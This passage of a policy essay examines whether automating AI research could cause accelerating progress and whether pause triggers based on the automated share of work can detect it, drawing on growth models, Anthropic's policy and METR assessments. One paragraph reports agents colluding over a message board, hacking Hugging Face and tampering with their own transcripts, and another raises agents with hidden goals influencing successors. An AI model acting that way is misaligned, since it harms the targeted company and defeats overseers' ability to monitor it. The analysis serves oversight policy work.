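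Tadepalli builds on the same kind of model but reaches a different conclusion because he lets the automated share keep rising. If the human-only share keeps halving, it never reaches zero, but it also never settles at a level that would permanently limit research. If it did settle, Aghion, Jones and Jones would be right. The disagreement is therefore mostly about the last tasks left to humans. Choosing which problems are worth working on might remain a human task for decades, or AI might take it over at about the same rate as everything else.

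Even a temporary acceleration could be very large and matter greatly to the society living through it. If 2 percent of research stayed with people forever, research capacity could still rise 50-fold at σ = 0 and about 23,000-fold at σ = 0.61. With a λ of 0.5, the pace of research could rise at most 7-fold at σ = 0 and about 150-fold at σ = 0.61, before new ideas became harder to find and slowed it again. The 150-fold figure is an upper limit rather than a prediction, because it requires an enormous amount of AI labour and a σ that stays the same under extreme conditions.

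*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the question to several areas of research that help one another, such as software and computer chips. Growth becomes explosive when two feedback loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In the first, progress in one field raises productivity in others, and in the second, a richer economy pays for more research. In a simulation calibrated to trends in AI, fully automating software research and automating 5 percent of research elsewhere led to unlimited growth within six years. The result still holds when some tasks are hard to automate, if automation advances fast enough.

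That last condition is close to Tadepalli's, so in two models with different structures, automating tasks quickly can make up for not automating all of them. The six-year simulation is weaker evidence about a laboratory with a 90 percent automated share, because it starts with AI already doing all software research. Chan and colleagues add that nobody has data on which research tasks will stay difficult to automate, or on how much they would hold back the rest.

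The wider feedback loops, which include chip design and production, are more likely to sustain acceleration but take effect more slowly. Forethought puts the chance that the software loop alone could sustain acceleration at about 50 percent, compared with 65 percent for better chip designs and 80 percent for making more chips. A company can use a better model for research almost immediately, but new chips take years to design and build. Tadepalli keeps the stock of chips fixed for this reason.

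### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues test whether the loop is already strong enough by multiplying three quantities and checking whether the product exceeds 1. The first is how much algorithmic efficiency improves when research effort grows. Algorithms are more efficient when training a model to a given level takes less computing. The second is how much research effort grows when models improve, and the third is how much a model's capability grows when algorithms improve.

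One estimate assumes that doubling research effort doubles algorithmic efficiency, because both have roughly tripled every year. Each doubling of effective compute adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. How much those points increase research effort is almost unknown, but for progress to accelerate, they would have to double it again. That requires about 15 percent more research effort for each point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15 percent more productive.

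The recent rate is lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when trials could not show that AI made engineers any faster. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated a fourfold gain, which is about 9 percent a point, compounded. At that rate, a doubling of algorithmic efficiency raises research effort by only about half. That is enough for little more than half of the next doubling, so progress on fixed inputs would slow down.

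The 9 percent is probably too high as an average, because the staff estimate likely overstates the gain and research depends on chips for experiments as well as labour. But an average over 16 points may hide a rise. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding models for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of better models on research has increased, and conclude that progress could accelerate in the near future. Chan and colleagues also judge that the gains have not yet reached the threshold but that newer systems are probably approaching it.

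In October, Anthropic's staff estimated a 12-fold gain, three times the spring figure. A threefold rise would pass the threshold if the models had improved by fewer than about seven points in between. However, informal polls cannot show that Anthropic has passed it, because their errors can be large enough to put a company on either side.

A different calculation is less encouraging for acceleration. If a laboratory divides its budget efficiently, the effect of better models on research effort equals the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers times a number that measures how far quality can replace quantity. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of that number between 0.15 and 0.3. At 0.3, the spending share would have to be about half to reach the threshold, and at 0.15 even 100 percent would fall just short. Nobody outside the companies knows the actual share,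 which is probably still low. The estimates date from 2023 and combine two studies that used different tasks, so the number may be very different for newer models.

Tadepalli's central estimates, by contrast, meet both conditions. The returns to research are close to 1 in both papers. The papers' conclusions differ because Tadepalli describes a future in which AI does nearly all the work, so that doubling AI's efficiency doubles research labour, while Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much today's research benefits from better models. Progress could therefore fall short of self-sustaining acceleration now and reach it later, even if the returns to research stay the same. METR's note describes the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues as very loose and a first draft. According to the note, the arguments that acceleration would fade are not overwhelming, so extended, rapid acceleration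 cannot be ruled out.

The acceleration could quite plausibly stall, though, because AI helps with some improvements more than others. Suppose training a model needs two processes that each use half the computing. If AI nearly eliminated the computing needed for one but could not improve the other, the total would fall only by half. This is Amdahl's law applied to computing. Progress would speed up, then stall until AI could also improve the second process, a pattern Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making models faster to run, and less in designing new architectures. The acceleration could also be limited to skills that are easy to check, such as mathematics and coding, while messier abilities lag behind.

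### Whether chips would stop the acceleration

If experiments need ever more chips, extra AI researchers will spend their time waiting for them. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives two estimates of the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily computing power and labour replace each other. The estimates, 2.58 and about zero, have opposite implications. If the elasticity is above 1, acceleration is possible, and it depends on whether AI labour grows fast enough to outpace the difficulty of finding ideas. If it is below 1, a fixed stock of chips limits research effort however many AI researchers there are. Progress could then accelerate only if each advance made the next one so much easier that human researchers alone would have set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

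Whitfill and Wu's data are not enough to show which estimate is right. They use 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to infer how the companies changed their mix of chips and staff as computing got cheaper relative to wages. They had no figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computing, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The second estimate depends on the number of large experiments a company can run, and this assumption keeps that number constant. They admit that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

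The assumption looks worse in light of a later Epoch AI estimate, reported by Cunningham and colleagues, that only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to final training runs and the rest to experiments. Experiments would then have used nine times as much computing as final runs, instead of a third as much. The two sources may define research computing differently, but a 27-fold gap in such a basic figure is a good reason to put little weight on either elasticity.

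The supply of training chips is a separate concern. Gundlach's results suggest that many improvements pay off only in larger models. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version, in which capability stops improving once there is too little training compute to use better algorithms. But companies have been adding chips for years, so researchers had good reason to look for methods that suit large models. They might have found other methods if they had expected a fixed supply of chips.

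The same uncertainty applies to small experiments. Chan and colleagues write that, based on limited data, a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and better extrapolation methods might remove this constraint. Training data could also run short, since the supply of internet text will not support even the current rate of progress past 2028. A shortage would matter less for AI research than for a field like biology, because AI agents can change their own code, test it and quickly see whether it worked.

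### How many researchers can work at once

The equation with λ assumes that each doubling of research capacity speeds up progress by the same proportion, whether from ten researchers to twenty or from ten million to twenty million. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that this cannot be right. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to design, install and test improvements in sequence. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* raises the similar possibility that a growing population of AI researchers would do the most easily divided work first, so each additional researcher would add less.

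In Trammell's model, useful research effort is the smaller of two quantities: the available research labour, and the amount of labour that current tools can divide, coordinate and combine. Software that lets a team of AI agents share a project raises the second. So far, research labour has usually been the smaller quantity, but automation could increase it so much that coordination becomes the limit. If coordination tools improve as fast as research labour grows, the earlier conclusions stand. If they improve more slowly than labour grows but faster than the technology itself improves, progress still accelerates, but more gradually. If they improve only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it.

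In the third case, the pace of progress rises permanently to a higher level but doesn't keep accelerating, even with high returns to research. While the pace was rising, this would look like a self-sustaining acceleration. Historical estimates of *r* cannot rule this case out, because they come from a period when companies had thousands of researchers rather than millions. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more cheaply, and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. Nobody has published such a test at the relevant scale.

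AI researchers may be easier to coordinate than people. New copies start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and results. But copies make the same mistakes and have similar ideas, so a thousand of them may explore fewer ideas than a thousand people would. Trammell expects the switch to AI researchers to bring a large one-time gain in coordination, followed by slower improvement.

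Some steps in AI research take time no matter how many researchers there are. In a training run, later computations have to wait for earlier ones, and Chan and colleagues report that the longest runs can take three months or more. Ord shows that how progress can accelerate is limited by how long each cycle of a feedback loop takes, which he calls the generation time. Progress can approach infinity within a finite time, as some models predict, only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. With a fixed generation time, progress can still be faster than exponential. For example, if each generation took three months, and AI improved by a factor of 2 in the first, 4 in the second, 8 in the third and 16 in the fourth, it would improve about a thousandfold in a year.

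A laboratory could shorten the cycle by training an existing model further instead of starting again, or by using more efficient algorithms to reach the same performance in less time. It is unclear how much either would shorten it. A three-month training run would not prevent acceleration, but it would give a laboratory some warning between generations.

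## Can a pause trigger based on the automated share miss that point?

A rule that pauses AI development at a fixed automated share can trigger before or after research starts to accelerate. The pace of research at a given share depends on how fast AI does its tasks, how much AI labour a laboratory has, and how well that labour replaces human judgement. At Anthropic, a 25 percent threshold would have triggered a pause about ten months after the date from which METR measures faster progress, or a few months before it, depending on which of the company's published shares the rule used. The share is still a useful warning sign because a laboratory can count it often and it bears on how much of the research people still oversee.

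### Who has proposed a threshold

The most prominent suggestion comes from the September 2026 paper on intelligence explosions by Chan and colleagues, whose coauthors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They ask policymakers to consider making companies report information that would help detect the start of an explosion. This includes the extent of automation, such as "the fraction of research contributions produced by AI systems", and the pace of progress, such as gains in algorithmic efficiency. They give no number for either, and a high fraction would be reported to governments and auditors without pausing anything. The closest they come to a pause rule is suggesting that continued development could depend on adequate safety measures, or on a limit to the pace of progress, meaning how far capabilities may rise in a given period.

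The March 2026 paper on metrics by Chan and colleagues mentions that policymakers may have to decide whether to require a minimum level of human involvement in AI research. Such a minimum would in effect cap the automated share, but the paper does not recommend a level.

No company or government is known to have bound itself to pause at a given automated share. Existing reporting rules would not show when a company reached such a share. According to the September paper, they either do not adequately cover companies' internal use of AI in research or do not specify which indicators to report. Toner and colleagues made a similar complaint in January about the first transparency laws.

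### Anthropic's threshold for speed

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for speed. NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* reported in spring 2025 that the company planned to add security protections if a model could fully automate the role of an entry-level Anthropic researcher or caused too much acceleration. The first condition resembles a share threshold set at 100 percent of one job. Neither condition called for a pause.

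The speed condition is now called "dramatic acceleration", and its threshold seems to be a doubling of the pace of progress. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report compared its own estimate with a factor of two, and Anthropic had earlier estimated what it would take to double overall progress. METR found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further after reading METR's November assessment and the policy, writing in a comment quoted by thezvi that the company seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

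Crossing the threshold does not automatically stop development. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi describes the policy as a plan the company can change at any time. In that account, the policy works mainly through a safety roadmap, a risk report every three to six months, and points at which senior executives, the board or the company's trust can veto a large advance in capabilities. The company report McCandlish has promised may show whether Anthropic agrees with Cotra.

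METR had warned in May that full automation is a poor threshold for danger. Anthropic argued in its February risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR objected that this argument overlooked possible substantial acceleration before full automation. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because later tests, including its own, indicated that the model could not do research in key fields. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic's case relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including its internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

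The events of 2026 support METR's objection. By its estimate, Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled by October, mostly because of AI, although Claude led only about a quarter of the research.

### One target pace, many shares

A regulator who wants to pause a laboratory when its research runs twice as fast has to convert that speed into an automated share. The next table does this with Amdahl's formula and with Tadepalli's formula for partial substitution, using his baseline elasticity of 0.61.

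| Assumption | Automated share at which research capacity doubles |
|---|---|
| Amdahl's law, automated tasks instant | 50% |
| Amdahl's law, automated tasks 3 times as fast | 75% |
| Amdahl's law, automated tasks twice as fast | 100% |
| Tadepalli's formula, AI labour equal to the staff's | 50% |
| Tadepalli's formula, AI labour twice the staff's | 31% |
| Tadepalli's formula, AI labour 10 times the staff's | 25% |
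| Tadepalli's formula, unlimited AI labour | 24% |

The 24 percent comes from the human-bottleneck bound, under which capacity doubles when (1 − *p*)^(−1/(1−σ)) equals 2, so 1 − *p* is 2^(−0.39), or 0.76. The 24 percent is much lower than Amdahl's 50 percent because abundant AI work makes up for some of the scarce human work. Tadepalli does not propose a trigger at this level, and the result depends on an elasticity that nobody has measured for AI research.

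Doubling research capacity also doesn't double the pace of progress. With a λ of 0.5, the illustrative value for how much parallel researchers duplicate one another's work, the pace doubles only when capacity quadruples. Other estimates of the increase needed are higher. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, guesses that overall progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast. It puts the figure implied by the AI Futures Project's model at about eight. Anthropic had estimated that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the gain it observed. The post interprets this as researchers working about 40 times as fast, which it argues would much more than double progress.

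| Gain in research labour needed to double the pace | Share under Amdahl's law with instant AI | Share under Tadepalli's formula with unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times (pace rises in proportion) | 50% | 24% |
| 4 times (λ = 0.5) | 75% | 42% |
| 5 times (Redwood Research's guess) | 80% | 47% |
| 8 times (AI Futures Project's model) | 88% | 56% |
| 40 times (implied by Anthropic's estimate) | 98% | 76% |

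The last three gains are for researchers who each work faster, whereas Tadepalli's formula uses total labour. More labour usually helps less than faster labour, so the right-hand figures in those rows are probably too low. Even so, the share that corresponds to a doubled pace could be anywhere from about a quarter to nearly all of the work. A regulator who chose 50 percent would be relying on one set of assumptions about how research works, with little evidence that they were right.

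### Why the trigger can fire late

A rule that counts only the work AI leads misses the gains from AI that assists people. Suppose AI helps with 90 percent of a laboratory's hours and makes that work twice as fast, but a person directs every step. Research goes 1.8 times as fast, but the AI-led share is zero, so no threshold on that share, however low, would trigger a pause. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly in this way, so the example may be close to what happened there in early 2026.

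Counting assisted work as automated solves this problem but creates the opposite one, because a laboratory can use AI in almost every task and gain little from it.

The automated share can also miss improvements in tasks that AI already does. In Tadepalli's model, the share counts tasks that both people and AI can do. If AI became better than the best researchers at choosing experiments, efficiency would rise in the model but the share would not change. Forecasts such as *AI 2027* attribute much of the expected acceleration to this kind of skill. A laboratory could therefore speed up a great deal while its share stayed at 95 percent.

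The model implies that the automated share is usually the wrong quantity to watch for self-sustaining acceleration, because efficiency is usually the harder of the two conditions to meet. Tadepalli therefore suggests that a policymaker who wants to slow frontier AI should prioritize slowing efficiency gains. At his central estimate, lowering the efficiency returns by about 6 percent would prevent self-sustaining acceleration in the model, however fast AI took over new tasks.

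This advice would be hard to turn into a rule because estimates of those returns are too uncertain for an auditor to tell whether a laboratory was 6 percent above the line or far below it. A cap on efficiency would also do little about a large temporary speedup from automating more tasks, and that speedup could matter as much to everyone outside the laboratory.

### Why it can fire early

A high automated share does not speed up research much when something else holds it back. If AI instantly did 90 percent of the labour in the project with six weeks of labour and four weeks of waiting for computers, the project would still take 4.6 weeks. It would be about 2.2 times as fast, compared with ten times if there were no waiting.

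A shortage of AI labour has a similar effect. With a 90 percent share, a σ of 0.61 and a λ of 0.5, the pace would rise by about 40 percent if AI labour equalled that of the human staff, and would rise about eightfold if AI labour were worth 100 times as much. Both cases would reach a threshold of 90 percent.

A pause trigger based on the share of code that AI writes is especially likely to give a false alarm, halting a laboratory that has gained little. One guess, from a post on Redwood Research's blog, is that engineers would become less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 percent of the code, because AI lets people easily produce a lot of code with very little value.

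False alarms delay useful work and make the trigger harder to defend the next time it fires. Chan and colleagues also warn that a government could use a badly designed rule to slow every company except one it favours.

### Why the threshold can move

The share depends on how a laboratory divides, rates and weights its work, and adjusting these choices becomes more tempting once a pause depends on them. Suppose Claude leads 26 of every 100 hours of work and does that part five times as fast as people, while the rest takes as long as before. The work then takes 79.2 hours instead of 100, a speedup of 1.26. If staff spend one extra hour directing the AI-led tasks step by step, those tasks may drop from AL4 to AL3 on Epoch AI's scale. The AI-led share would then fall from 26 percent to zero, while the speedup would fall only to 1.25.

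If the staff used that hour to check the work carefully, the change might improve safety. But a quick, careless approval could have the same effect on the figure. An outside auditor would need to see the tasks and their ratings to tell which had happened, and Anthropic publishes only the totals.

The automated share can also change unintentionally. In a comment on Redwood Research's blog, a reader called the fraction of work done by AI a "relatively useless" measure because having AI changes which work a company does. A laboratory might use cheap agents to run thousands of minor checks that it would never have paid people to do. If it counted those checks as research, its automated share would rise even if AI had replaced no human work.

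### How much warning it gives

The closer a threshold is to full automation, the less time it leaves to respond before research could become extremely fast. If METR's time horizon keeps doubling every 131 days, Tadepalli's central estimates roughly imply that the share would go from 50 to 90 percent in about seven and a half months, and from 90 to 99 percent in about 11 more. In that second period, Amdahl's limit on the speedup would rise from 10-fold to 100-fold.

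Verifying a reported share also takes time. KSL reports that METR based its assessment of Anthropic on about 11 weeks of access. If a laboratory reported a share of 90 percent and outsiders took 11 weeks to verify it, the share would have reached about 94 percent by then, and the limit on the speedup would have risen from 10 to 17. If nobody checked until Anthropic's next risk report, which may be three to six months away, the limit could be between 19 and 35.

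These times depend on Tadepalli's mapping from task length to automated share. If the last tasks require judgement and resist automation for years, a regulator would have more time but could not know that in advance.

### Replaying the thresholds at Anthropic

Anthropic has published three figures that a pause trigger could have used: the share of research that Claude leads, the share in which Claude at least does large portions under close direction, and Claude's share of merged code. It gave the second figure only for August 2026. The code share rose from low single digits in January 2025 to more than 80 percent in May 2026.

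The table gives estimates of when each would have crossed 25, 50 and 90 percent. Where a threshold lies between or beyond the published points, the dates come from two simple paths, a straight line and an S-shaped curve.

| Threshold | Research that Claude leads | Research that Claude leads or does in large part | Merged code that Claude wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | About August 2026 | By August 2026 | Between June and September 2025 |
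| 50% | Between October 2026 and February 2027 | By August 2026 | Between November 2025 and January 2026 |
| 90% | Between February and December 2027 | By August 2026 | Probably after May 2026 |

METR's main estimate compares progress since October 2025 with the period before. Relative to that date, a 25 percent threshold on Claude-led research would have fired about ten months late, a 50 percent threshold 12 to 16 months late, and a 90 percent threshold 16 to 26 months late. A 25 percent threshold on merged code would have fired one to four months early. Changing the measure moves the date by about a year, more than changing the threshold from 25 to 50 percent does on either measure.

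The early result for code is weak evidence that the share of code predicts acceleration. Two published points are too few to show when the code share passed 25 percent, and METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in the late 2025 acceleration. METR also divides its data at October 2025, so progress may have sped up gradually on either side of that date.

The date that matters for a pause trigger is when AI itself began to speed up progress substantially, and nobody has measured it. If that happened in April 2026, a 25 percent threshold on Claude-led research would have fired only four months late, while the same threshold on code would have fired seven to ten months early. Moving the date to April 2026 makes the research trigger look better and the code trigger look worse.

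### The case for using the share

A trigger on the pace of progress would not require converting share to speed, and it would match the call by Anthropic's chief executive in September for the industry to slow "the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". But the pace is hard to measure soon enough, because a laboratory has to finish several models before a trend is visible. METR published its estimate in November 2026, 13 months after the date from which it measures the faster growth, and the margin of error was still wide. If the rule had fired at a factor of two, the company and its auditors would have been left arguing about whether 1.97 counted. On this evidence, a 25 percent threshold on Claude-led research would have fired ten months late, but still about three months before METR published its result.

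A laboratory can count the automated share every month from records it already keeps and publish the total without revealing its methods. Anthropic released its index voluntarily but redacted much of METR's evidence on pace. Outsiders may find a public figure that is only loosely connected to pace more useful than a better one that stays private.

The share can also rise before the pace does, because a new method affects benchmark scores only after someone trains a model with it. A rising share could therefore be an early sign of faster progress. At Anthropic, however, faster growth began while Claude led almost none of the work. The share of AI-led work could become a better early sign if autonomous work starts to matter more, and METR saw some indications that it soon will.

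The strongest reason to watch the share is that automation would leave people understanding and controlling less of the research, even if progress does not speed up. Toner and colleagues describe this danger alongside another, that people would have less time to respond to new capabilities. Suppose AI leads 70 percent of the work at a laboratory that is short of chips, so its models improve no faster than before. A trigger based on pace would never fire, although within a few years the staff might no longer know how their training code works.

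Chan and colleagues define the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much people achieve. Automation can widen the gap because researchers lose the hands-on knowledge they need to spot errors, work arrives faster than people can review it, and a company may employ fewer people to review it. Automation can also narrow the gap because AI agents leave detailed logs, can be monitored constantly and free researchers' time for checking, though a company may instead spend that time making its models more capable. The automated share does not indicate which effect is larger, so it can only measure how much work needs oversight.

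The July 2026 break-in at the AI company Hugging Face shows why unsupervised work matters. About 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work separately on cybersecurity tests, coordinated through a makeshift message board, hacked into the company and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. The agents were not doing AI research, but Chan and colleagues warn that agents with hidden goals could use automated research to influence their successors. Neither danger depends on how fast the research goes.

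A rule that uses one measure of the automated share for both pace and oversight would serve at least one of them badly. Most of the speedup so far comes from work that AI does under close direction, so a rule about pace has to count that work. For oversight, the work that AI leads matters more, because people are least involved in it.

### Figures that would make a share interpretable

Chan and colleagues argue that no single metric tracks automation or its effects perfectly, but that several together can make up for one another's weaknesses. The most useful metrics to add to a threshold on the automated share are those that resolve the ambiguities above.

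| Figure to publish or give to auditors | What it adds to the share |
|---|---|
| A fixed task list, with the rating of each task and the hours it took before automation | Shows whether the share rose because AI did more or because the definitions changed |
| Task speedup, after checking and repair | At a 50% share, separates a laboratory that works 1.2 times as fast (tasks 1.5 times as fast) from one that works 1.8 times as fast (tasks 10 times as fast) |
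| AI labour compared with the staff's | Shows whether a 90% share could mean twice the research capacity or many times more |
| Growth in training compute and in AI efficiency | Separates better software from more chips, and bears on whether acceleration could sustain itself |
| The share of AI-led work that a person reviewed, and the defects that reviews missed | Shows whether human oversight has kept up |
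| Use of AI in high-stakes decisions, and attempts by AI to subvert its instructions | Shows how much damage an error or a misaligned system could do |

The fixed task list matters most for a trigger, because without it a company could move the threshold by relabelling its work. The task speedup is most important for estimating the speed of research.

Companies already have some of these figures. Chan and colleagues consider it relatively easy to collect staff numbers, the division of computing power and the share of spending that goes to computing. Tracking how researchers spend their time takes more effort, and looking back for errors that reviewers missed takes the most.

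The automated share can be more informative when paired with the fraction of AI-led work that people review. If the share of AI-led work rose from 26 to 50 percent while people kept reviewing the same fraction of it and the rate of missed defects stayed level, the case for an immediate pause would be weak. If the review rate halved as the share rose, the case would be much stronger, even if the models were improving no faster.

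Companies may refuse to publish figures that help competitors. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect some of these figures in confidence and perhaps release industry-wide totals. They consider good candidates to be the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, how computing is divided, and what share of spending goes to it. Embedded evaluators could do the same for one company if they see the task ratings as well as the total.
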